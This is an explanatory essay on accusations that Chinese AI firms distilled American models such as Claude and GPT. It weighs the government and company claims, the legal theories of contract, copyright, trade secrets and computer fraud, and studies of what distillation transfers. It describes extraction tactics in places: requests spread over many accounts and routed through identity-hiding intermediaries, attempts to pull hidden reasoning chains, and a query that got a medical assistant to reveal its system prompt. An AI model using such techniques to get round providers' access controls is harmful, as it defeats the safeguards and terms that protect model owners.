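CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds detail about DeepSeek and Moonshot. The agencies say DeepSeek used four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of ChatGPT, and Grok 4 to generate training data for R1 and another model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so DeepSeek can only have used it for later work. The agencies also say Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5.

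The agencies describe the evasion much as the companies did. The accused firms allegedly spread requests over many accounts and sent them through intermediaries that hide the customer's identity and location.

An advisory from three agencies carries more weight than a company's blog post, partly because the agencies may have intelligence that no company has, but it is unclear how much of the advisory is independent of the companies' claims. The traffic ran through the American companies' servers, so they are the likely source for the list of which models each Chinese firm used. The totals don't suggest a separate count either. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes the agencies as citing "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", and Anthropic's claims alone add up to about 45 million exchanges. If the agencies relied mainly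 on the companies' reports, the advisory gives the accusation more authority but adds little new evidence.

The agencies and Anthropic give different dates for Alibaba's distillation of Claude. The agencies place it in late 2025, according to The Next Web's summary, while Anthropic's letter describes a campaign in the spring of 2026. In February, Anthropic had named three other companies but not Alibaba. There may have been two campaigns, and Anthropic may have discovered the earlier one late or chosen not to publicise it. If so, the advisory and the letter concern different events, and neither confirms the other.

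The agencies' most far-reaching claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy. This is an inference, because logs can show that a company sent millions of requests, but not how much of its training data came from the answers or how its models would have performed without them. An accuser would need the companies' internal training records to settle the point. A US official gave Reuters a similar assessment, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed it, saying distillation was one factor among several.

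The agencies also criticized the figure that made DeepSeek famous, a training cost of $5.6 million. They say it leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek acquired through malicious distillation. But DeepSeek never presented the figure as a full cost. Its technical report on V3, the model in question, limits the figure to the official training run and excludes earlier research, including research on data. The agencies are right that popular accounts were misleading in treating the figure as the full cost, but this would be true even if DeepSeek had distilled nothing.

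They wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them, and the word "likely" shows that even the awareness is an inference.

They are less cautious in their advice to providers, suggesting that a provider could subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Such mistakes are more likely when attributions are uncertain, particularly when a reseller mixes requests from distillers and programmers in the same accounts.

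### Evidence from Chinese documents

The best evidence from outside the dispute is a Reuters review of Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, published in November 2026 and carried by AsiaOne. The review used what Chinese researchers and companies had written about their own work, so it did not depend on American companies' logs.

Alibaba, one of the companies the agencies accuse, has itself described distilling an American competitor's models. In an April 2025 paper, its researchers described using two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to write training examples in foreign languages. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. Qwen competes with OpenAI's models, so this may have broken OpenAI's terms of service, but the paper alone doesn't show whether an exception applied.

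The review also found cases outside the six companies. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then using those plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. Reuters also found specialist workers who prepare the material and companies that had built software to automate the process.

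A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese teams with limited computing power because they can make an expensive request to an American model once, keep the answer if it is useful, and train on it repeatedly. Alibaba is one of the accused companies, but the engineer is anonymous and, in AsiaOne's account, described a motive, not a particular campaign against Claude or GPT-5.

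The documents make the American accusations more plausible but don't prove the most serious of them. Publishing a paper that names GPT-4o as the source of the training data is close to the opposite of hiding behind thousands of false accounts. The published work used older OpenAI models, often to train small ones, whereas the agencies allege that Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. The April paper shows that Alibaba's researchers knew how to distil an OpenAI model and saw nothing shameful in it, but it doesn't confirm the alleged campaign.

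Reuters examined more than 300 documents, but that figure is not a count of cases of distillation from American models. Some of the documents are government papers that encourage distillation in general as a way to make AI cheaper, but don't instruct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' cautious wording about Beijing and doesn't support the stronger claim that the government ordered the campaigns.

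### What the accused companies say

The companies have said little publicly. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter, and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's. The Next Web reported that none of the six answered requests for comment on the advisory. Xian's post about the 15 days came from an employee's account on X. China's commerce ministry made the broadest denial, calling the agencies' allegations groundless, as Chen and Li reported.

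Their silence is weak evidence either way. An innocent company would have some reason to deny the accusations, but lawyers might tell any company facing possible sanctions to say nothing. The silence does leave outsiders without a specific reply to weigh against most of the accusations, such as an alternative explanation for the metadata or the synchronised accounts.

DeepSeek is the exception, because it has described how it trained R1. Mahmood treats that account almost as an admission. He told the House committee that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and then that it had described in a paper how it used "external data" to improve the model. But external data could include public datasets, text from the web or material that contractors wrote, so the phrase doesn't mean that any of it came from OpenAI.

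*Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, along with the reviewers' questions and the company's answers. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It said that R1's base model was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the company had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI at that stage. But it conceded that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly.

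Igor Babuschkin of xAI had given much the same explanation for Grok in 2023, and it is plausible in both cases. Accidental collection could explain why a model sometimes sounds like ChatGPT. But if OpenAI's letter is right that people connected with DeepSeek disguised their access to OpenAI's models, accidental collection would not explain why they did so.

The denial and the letter could both be true. DeepSeek was describing how it built R1, which it released in January 2025, while OpenAI's letter was mainly about what DeepSeek's employees had done since then. They conflict directly only over R1, where OpenAI has stated a suspicion and DeepSeek has denied it. OpenAI has not published the account records that might show what DeepSeek collected in late 2024. DeepSeek released R1's parameters for anyone to download, but not the training data, which would show whether it included OpenAI's answers.

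## Is distillation theft?

Even if the Chinese companies did train their models on answers from Claude and GPT, it doesn't follow that they stole anything. The three security agencies alleged theft of trade secrets in September, according to Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more careful. He threatened sanctions against distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation doesn't.

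The argument that distillation is theft goes like this:

1. AI companies have a right to exclude others from what their models' answers carry, including the abilities another model can learn from them.
2. The distiller took this without permission or by improper means.
3. Therefore the distiller stole it.

Officials have focused on how the distillers gained access to the models, which helps show whether they had permission or used improper means. They have said much less about why the companies should have a right to exclude anyone, though distillation can't be theft without such a right.

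Several wrongs are easy to confuse here. A cookery school, for example, might make its pupils promise not to open a restaurant nearby. A pupil who opens one anyway has broken a contract. If he reprints the school's handbook and sells it, he infringes copyright, and if he picks the office lock and photographs a secret recipe, he misappropriates a trade secret. Enrolling under a false name after the school has banned him is a kind of fraud. Carrying off the oven is theft in the ordinary sense. A stranger who opens a café next door because the school has made the street popular is only free-riding, which is usually legal.

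Copying can be theft even when the original stays in place. Federal criminal law treats photographing a secret recipe as theft of trade secrets, for example. Distillers also leave the original model in place, so whether they are stealing depends on whether the law protects what they copied. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) adds that the legal stakes depend on how the distiller gained access to the teacher model and what limits governed that access.

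### Breach of contract

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid distillation, in slightly different words. Under OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, its contract for business and API customers, a customer may not reverse engineer the service or, apart from permitted exceptions, "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for individual users, also prohibit extracting output automatically and getting around rate limits. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023), from around the time Grok launched, already ruled out competing models and "model extraction or stealing attacks", so these bans are not a response to DeepSeek.

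Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, its contract for schools, forbid customers from using its services to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". They also ban unapproved reselling, reverse engineering and helping anyone else do these things. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, reproduces the same clause from Anthropic's main commercial terms.

The word "develop" in OpenAI's contract is broader than "train". If a company tests its model against GPT, finds that its own is weak at geometry, and fixes the weakness with its own data, it hasn't distilled anything. But it has arguably used OpenAI's output to develop a competing model, and so broken the contract.

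A company that catches a customer doing this can close the account and ask a court to order the customer to stop or to pay damages. Damages for breach of contract compensate for a loss, and the loss here is hard to measure. The customer usually paid for the answers, so the provider would have to show that it lost other business because the customer's model improved, and how much of the improvement came from the answers. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*, California law governs OpenAI's terms for individuals. That law doesn't allow punitive damages for a simple breach.

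Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model developer had sought money or a court order for a breach of its terms of use, although violations were common. They thought this was probably because the companies might lose. Courts in some parts of the United States won't enforce a contract that forbids copying material that copyright law allows people to copy, and a judge might also refuse, on antitrust or public policy grounds, to enforce a ban on competition.

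The first of these doubts rests on preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Two recent rulings in suits against AI companies reached different results. In December 2025 a New York federal judge ruled that preemption barred the publisher Ziff Davis from suing OpenAI for unjust enrichment over the use of its articles in training, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Three months later a federal court in California held that preemption did not bar Reddit's claims against Anthropic, including breach of contract and unjust enrichment. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) attributes that result largely to Reddit's user agreements and technical safeguards.

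Unjust enrichment is the legal claim closest to a complaint about free-riding, but OpenAI defeated such a claim in New York and would have some trouble bringing one against a distiller there. The Reddit ruling is more useful to the AI companies because it suggests that a contract with users can be enforced even where copyright offers no help. Anthropic lost on this point when Reddit sued it, but could benefit from the ruling if it sued a distiller.

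A contract binds only those who accept it. A reseller may have accepted Anthropic's terms even if the Chinese developer behind it did not. Anthropic could sue the reseller for breach, but to hold the developer liable, it would need to prove that the developer agreed to the terms through an agent or knowingly induced the reseller to break them.

Collecting from a company in China would be even harder. An American judgment is of little use unless the defendant has assets in the United States or a Chinese court agrees to enforce it. OpenAI's terms for individuals require arbitration. That might help a little, because China belongs to the treaty under which most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards, but OpenAI would first have to prove to an arbitrator who was behind the accounts.

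So a distiller that accepted the terms has very probably broken them, and this is the easiest claim to make. But it is very different from theft, because breaking a promise about how to use something doesn't mean that the other party owned it. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that if every violation of a website's terms counted as theft, there would be no limit to what the word covers.

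### Copyright

Copyright would give the companies a right to exclude others, including people who never signed a contract with them. But claiming it raises two problems. The first is that the companies give away whatever rights they have in their models' output. OpenAI assigns its rights to the user, and Anthropic does the same for commercial customers, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Customers want this because few businesses would build a product out of text that somebody else owned.

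The second problem is that there is usually no copyright to assign, because American copyright requires a human author. According to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone the author of the result. The Office also rejected the idea of changing the law to counter foreign companies that distill American models. If a person does contribute enough to an answer, for example by editing it heavily, that person owns the copyright, not the provider.

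Copyright also wouldn't help a company that argued the distiller had copied the model and not just its text. It protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or a method of doing something. A student model that learns to factorise polynomials from Claude has learned a method. Copyright can protect software code, but distillation doesn't copy the teacher's code. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* likens distillation to studying how a program behaves without seeing its code. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers even a model's parameters, which they think a court might treat as purely functional.

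That leaves the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. A block on Chinese users looks more like a lock than the notices to web crawlers that didn't qualify as one in the Ziff Davis case. But the Act doesn't apply if copyright doesn't protect the models' answers.

### Trade secrets

The agencies' accusation of trade-secret theft is more likely to succeed, because a trade secret needs no human author. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The information must also be valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. The Act doesn't list reasonable measures, so courts look at what the owner did, such as limiting access or requiring confidentiality agreements.

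The owner must then show that somebody acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully. The Act defines improper means to include "theft, bribery, misrepresentation", breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage. It expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it, as when a company buys a competitor's engine and takes it apart.

Lawyers disagree most about whether distillation is reverse engineering. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) raises the question about DeepSeek and treats it as open. The Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law asks whether courts will compare systematic prompting to taking apart a product bought on the open market, or to flying a plane over an unfinished factory to see what is inside.

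Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that the exception can't protect a distiller, because it protects someone who owns a product outright and an API customer has only a licence to use the answers on stated conditions. This is reasonable for the model, which the customer never owns, but less convincing for the answers, which the customer owns under the contracts.

Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes it as unsettled whether breaking the contract counts as improper means. The wording of the contracts favours the distiller. The Act refers to a duty to maintain secrecy, but the clauses quoted above restrict competition and don't require customers to keep the answers secret. People post ChatGPT's replies online all the time. Using a false identity is different, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. If Anthropic's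 account is right, the Chinese developers used improper means.

A trade-secret claim requires a secret as well as improper means, however, and it is hard to call an answer secret when anybody can buy it. Sokhansanj thinks this defeats most trade-secret claims over distillation. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* reaches much the same conclusion under European law, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat outputs as confidential when thousands of users can see them.

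The companies could argue that the secret is what the model has learned as a whole, which no single answer reveals. Mondaq quotes one version of this argument, which defines the secret as "the aggregate of learned representations" that cost billions of dollars to develop and that the owner releases only through controlled access. A distiller with 13 million answers might learn much about that secret, even though a few thousand customers asking a few questions each would not.

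The best precedent for this argument is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's website, but a competitor allegedly collected so many that it acquired a valuable part of the underlying database. A federal appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed, so collecting enough public answers can sometimes expose a secret. Sokhansanj considers the case the outer limit of the theory, since it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

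Another difference is that Compulife's database existed before anyone scraped the website, and every quote revealed a piece of it. Claude composes each reply on request, so there is no stored table of answers for a distiller to reassemble. A student model trained on those replies roughly imitates some of Claude's abilities, but it has different parameters, and the distiller doesn't learn what the company keeps secret about how Claude works.

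Toner suggested a narrower theory to the Senate, that a court could potentially treat distillation as acquiring a trade secret by improper means if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data. This might apply to a developer who got a model to repeat confidential examples it had memorised. But ordinary distillation produces new text, which isn't a copy of the original training data just because it serves the same purpose.

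Hidden reasoning is the most promising candidate for a trade secret. In July, Sokhansanj wrote that his conclusion would change if distillers could obtain full nonpublic reasoning chains, but that there was no evidence they were doing so. OpenAI has since accused Moonshot of trying to extract them. Withholding the chains from users is a measure to keep them secret, and they could be valuable because competitors don't have them. If Moonshot obtained them by getting around OpenAI's protections, OpenAI would have a much stronger claim than if Moonshot had collected ordinary answers.

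Even supporters of tough action hesitate to call distillation theft in general. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says whether outputs qualify as trade secrets is a "novel question", and favors sanctions partly for that reason. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, told The New York Times that it wasn't clear whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* (2026).

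### Fraud and unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the authorisation they have. It applies whether or not the information was secret, and regardless of who owned it. This is a great advantage to a company that can't establish a right in its models' answers.

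The limits of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act come mainly from *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a police database, which he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because what mattered was which parts of the computer he was allowed to enter, whatever his purpose. A distiller who opens an account honestly is in much the same position. It is allowed to ask Claude questions, and doing so isn't hacking even if it plans to use the answers in a forbidden way.

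This changes when a distiller uses false identities or evades blocks. Anthropic would refuse an account to a developer in Beijing that disclosed its real name and location. A company that returns under new names after a ban also knows that the provider has refused it. In both cases the distiller uses deception to get access it isn't allowed to have, while the police officer only misused access already granted.

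Sokhansanj finds some support for this in *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who got past the login on a public state website by entering other people's details and extracted protected records. The comparison is strongest when a distiller uses stolen accounts, and weaker when someone opens a new account under an invented name and receives the same answers as every other customer. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes some resellers who pool free credits or split subscriptions, which may be legal, and others who use accounts opened with stolen credit cards.

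Fraud law might also apply, since the distiller lied to get access. But federal wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, so a prosecutor would still face the question of whether the model's answers are anyone's property. The case is much simpler if the distiller paid with a stolen credit card, because someone clearly lost money.

These are the best legal tools against the conduct Anthropic describes. Just Security also argues that the CFAA may fit more directly than trade-secret law, but warns that prosecutors would struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China under any statute. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains that the bill a House committee advanced in April would rely on sanctions instead. In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked Congress for new tools to "criminalize intentional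 distillation that violates terms of service". His request suggests that existing law did not already make this a crime.

### The lawsuits so far

The closest thing to a legal test came from OpenEvidence, which sells an AI assistant to doctors. In 2025 it sued three competitors over how they had queried its product. It filed the first suit in February, against Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) also alleged computer fraud, circumvention of digital locks, breach of contract and unfair competition. The suit raised nearly every theory at once, but no court considered them together. Doximity, another of the three competitors, bought Pathway, and in October OpenEvidence dropped the suit to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025).

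OpenEvidence's case against Doximity concerned the system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives its model. The defendants admitted submitting queries about it, including one that asked the assistant to classify an antibiotic and then give its prompt. The defendants argued that nothing was secret if anyone could ask for it. OpenEvidence didn't contest the point. It dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims and kept its contract claims, which survived a second motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction*.

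The third suit, against Veracity Health, came closest to distillation. OpenEvidence alleged Veracity had asked more than 600 carefully designed questions and used the answers to build a model that imitated its own. OpenEvidence claimed breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but not theft of trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because any user could see the answers. The parties settled in autumn 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025), so the court never decided whether building the model was unlawful.

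A plaintiff can drop a claim for many reasons, including cost, and three cases about one medical company are a small sample. But OpenEvidence's reliance on contract is informative, because it had every reason to use the strongest claim available. The frontier labs have been even more cautious. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that Anthropic announced no lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax when it accused them in February 2026.

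### Five hard cases

The table applies each kind of claim to five people or companies that learn from an AI model. The entries are judgments about how American law would probably treat an ordinary version of each case.

| Case | Breach of contract | Copyright infringement | Trade-secret misappropriation | Computer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human student learns from ChatGPT | No | No | No | No |
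| A developer trains a model on web pages full of ChatGPT text | No | Not OpenAI's | No | No |
| A rival pays in its own name and trains on the answers | Yes | No | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A rival does the same through false accounts | Yes, by the rival or its reseller | No | Unlikely, unless it gets hidden material | Plausible |
| A thief copies the model's parameters | Only if the thief had signed something | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |

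A chemistry undergraduate who spends a year asking ChatGPT about reaction mechanisms may become a good chemist and even write a textbook. Few people would say she stole chemistry from OpenAI, even though she learned it from ChatGPT's answers. If OpenAI had a general right to the knowledge in those answers, she would need its permission to use it. Defenders of the labs can reply that she is one person and learns slowly, while a model trained on ChatGPT's answers can learn from millions of them and then serve millions of customers. That difference in scale and competition is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it doesn't show that OpenAI owned the knowledge.

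The web-page case matters because xAI gave this explanation for Grok in 2023, and DeepSeek later gave a similar one for R1's base model. If they were telling the truth, they did nothing to OpenAI that these laws forbid. Henderson and Lemley explain that the terms don't attach to the text, so a competitor who finds a reply online hasn't agreed to any restriction on it. People who wrote other parts of those pages might have their own copyright claims. It is harder to accept that a developer isn't liable if it pays somebody to post answers so that it can "find" them, and a court might then hold it responsible for inducing a breach.

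On the facts so far, the paying rival has done little more than break its promise. The provider sold it the answers and assigned it the rights to them. A trade-secret claim would succeed only if a court found a secret in those answers and also accepted that breaking the promise made the rival's means of obtaining it improper.

A rival that collects the same answers through false accounts has behaved worse, and may have committed a crime, but the answers are no more secret than before and the provider has no better claim to own them. The rival used deception to obtain access. Some criminal codes count obtaining property by deception as theft, which would fit a distiller who paid with a stolen card. A distiller who pays full price under a false name is closer to a banned pupil who enrols in a cookery school again.

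Someone who copies a model's parameters without permission has stolen something on almost any definition. The owner guards the file as a secret and would lose a great deal if a competitor had it. Toner described models as the companies' "crown jewels". Whoever takes the file gets all of the model's abilities at once, without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. Toner also pointed to a conviction under existing law. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of economic espionage for taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. That case didn't involve distillation, and prosecutors didn't need a new theory of who owns a model's answers.

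A rival that distils a model through false accounts is a deceptive customer, so "fraud" or "unauthorised access" describes the wrong more accurately than "theft". Calling it theft equates it with taking the model file itself. The main exception is the hidden-reasoning allegation against Moonshot, because it concerns material that OpenAI does not sell to anyone.

### The legal effect of Musk's admission

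Musk said that AI companies generally distill one another's models. Even if he was right, that would help a defendant very little in a contract case. Judges sometimes use an industry's customs to interpret an unclear term, but a clear promise still binds a company even if others commonly break it. The custom also wouldn't excuse using false identities, which Musk didn't describe as standard practice.

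Custom matters more for trade secrets, where the law refers to reasonable measures and proper means. A defendant could argue that a company has done little to keep anything secret if it sells answers to competitors, knowing that they all train on them. OpenAI would reply that its terms forbid such training and that it blocks the accounts it catches. Legal Layer lists four major providers that ban the use of their outputs to build competing models, including SpaceXAI, Musk's own AI business. These bans make it difficult to argue that the industry has accepted the practice, however common it may be.

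OpenAI could choose not to sue xAI and still keep its rights against DeepSeek. A company waives a contractual right when it knowingly gives it up, and waiving it for one customer doesn't waive it for the others. It is also normal to sue only the defendant who did the most damage. Trade secrets are again a partial exception, since an owner who knowingly lets some competitors take a secret will find it harder to prove, in a case against the rest, that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret. Musk's testimony doesn't show that OpenAI knew what xAI was doing, or allowed it.

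OpenAI may not have decided against suing xAI. California generally gives a plaintiff four years to sue over a written contract, so if xAI broke OpenAI's terms while preparing Grok in late 2023, OpenAI would have until late 2027. Musk lost his own case against OpenAI because he had waited too long to sue.

A court would normally allow OpenAI to use testimony by xAI's head against xAI, so Musk's words would be useful in such a suit, but they wouldn't be enough to win it. OpenAI would have to prove that xAI had accepted its terms, that xAI used output covered by those terms, that no exception applied and that OpenAI lost something as a result. Musk's answer of "partly" doesn't prove any of this. If xAI's engineers downloaded a public collection of ChatGPT's replies, his answer was true and xAI may have broken no contract.

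Musk's remark about validation wouldn't necessarily help xAI, because OpenAI's ban on using its output to "develop" competing models may cover validation as well as training.

Musk's testimony would probably help OpenAI most at the start of a lawsuit, when a judge decides whether the accusation is plausible enough to continue. xAI's own lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees failed at this stage. A judge dismissed it in June 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. OpenAI could begin a contract case against xAI with a sworn statement from Musk, who ran the company. If the judge let the case continue, OpenAI could demand xAI's training records and account histories, which would reveal far more than Musk did.

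Musk's testimony provides almost no evidence for a charge of trade-secret theft or computer fraud, because he didn't say how xAI got its material. Which of the hard cases applies depends on whether xAI paid openly for OpenAI's answers or disguised itself to get them.

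## Does distillation take away a competitive advantage?

A company can lose its lead to competitors who hire well, copy what is legal to copy, or charge less, and the law mostly allows this. So even if distillation isn't theft, the leading labs could still be right that it takes away an advantage they paid for. Whether they are right depends less on the law than on what one model learns from another's answers.

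A lab has a competitive advantage if its models can do things that other companies' models can't, if it can build or run equally good models for less, or if it reaches a given capability first. Distillation doesn't make the teacher model any worse, but it can shorten the time the lab spends ahead of its competitors. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on a model that earns an extra $200 million a month until a competitor matches it. A lead of eight months brings in $1.6 billion. If distillation cuts the lead to four months, the lab earns $800 million and loses money on the model. These figures are invented, but *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that cheap imitation weakens the incentive to invest in research.

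The example assumes that distillation halved the lead. The actual reduction depends on how much ability the student model gains and how soon its developer would have caught up anyway.

### What passes from teacher to student

In 2023, distillation seemed to copy mostly a model's style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic tests of knowledge and programming, these models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily.

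That result is now dated. The students were small, and ChatGPT's answers at the time did not include the long working that reasoning models write. Two years later, DeepSeek's paper on R1 reported a much larger transfer, with R1 as the teacher. DeepSeek took two copies of an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It fine-tuned one on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and trained the other with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the distilled copy scored 72.6 percent and the other scored 47.0 percent. On a set of programming problems, they scored 57.2 and 40.2 percent.

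This suggests that a follower gains more from a good teacher than from its own reinforcement learning. However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a copy of the same base model trained with a newer reinforcement-learning recipe beat a distilled copy on average across three sets of mathematics problems. The distilled copies in the two studies learned from different data, so neither result overturns the other. A copy trained with another recipe did less well, possibly because its practice questions were too easy. Reinforcement learning has probably improved since early 2025, but it is still easy to get wrong. Distillation spares a developer some of that difficulty, though it will spare them less as good recipes become public.

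Two controlled tests from 2026 resemble the alleged conduct more closely because they used American commercial models as teachers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Meta Llama model on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade a small Alibaba model's attempts.

| Student | Teacher | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 mini | School-level word problems | 3% | 55% |
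| Llama, 3 billion parameters | GPT-5.4 mini | Competition mathematics | 11% | 15% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | GPT-5.2 | 2024 American mathematics contest | 24% | 65% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | GPT-5.2 | Graduate-level science | 36% | 37% |

For Llama, "before" means a version trained on questions and answers without the working. Llama learned to solve the word problems almost as well from Claude and Gemini as from GPT. Part of the improvement may be in how it formatted its answers, though. With no extra training, Llama scored under 1 percent, so low that it probably wasn't setting out its answers as the test required.

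The gains from distillation are large but narrow. Hong's student model improved by 21 to 41 points on four sets of contest mathematics problems, but by less than two points on tests of science, medical answers and following instructions. This fits the exception Gudibande's team found in 2023, that a student mainly learns what the teacher's answers cover. A rival therefore can't copy a competitor's whole lead through distillation at once, but it can target the skills customers pay for. Coding and tool use, which Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly took from Claude, are an obvious choice.

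The most capable model is also not always the best teacher. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he adds that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

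A student model can also overtake its teacher. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus. He thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A Chinese model could in principle pass an American one in the same way. But a developer that wants to stay ahead also needs new methods, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that these have mostly come from the companies with the most computing power. According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a model on OpenAI's answers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

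### How much text the alleged campaigns produced

Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Whether those numbers are large depends on which stage of training the exchanges were for.

Assume that each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, about three pages of text. DeepSeek's share is then

$$150{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 300 \text{ million tokens}$$

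and Alibaba's is

$$28{,}800{,}000 \times 2{,}000 = 57.6 \text{ billion tokens}$$

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The post-training dataset it prepared with R1 had about 800,000 examples.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 150,000 | 28.8 million |
| Tokens, at 2,000 each | 300 million | 57.6 billion |
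| Share of a 14.8-trillion-token pretraining run | 0.002% | 0.4% |
| Compared with 800,000 post-training examples | 19% | 36 times as many |

A few hundred thousand good examples can visibly change how a model behaves in post-training, although even the Alibaba figure would be negligible in pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns language, facts and some reasoning from an enormous amount of text, most of it irrelevant to any particular skill. By post-training, it already has most of that knowledge and ability, and the developer is teaching it when and how to use them, for example to check a proof before answering or to run a program's tests after changing the code. Every post-training example can focus on the behavior the developer wants to teach.

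Counting examples overstates the DeepSeek figure, because R1's examples were long. The research group Epoch AI estimated that R1's fine-tuning set contained 6.4 billion tokens, or about 8,000 per example. Measured in tokens, DeepSeek's 300 million are 5 percent of such a set, and Alibaba's total is nine times the size of the set.

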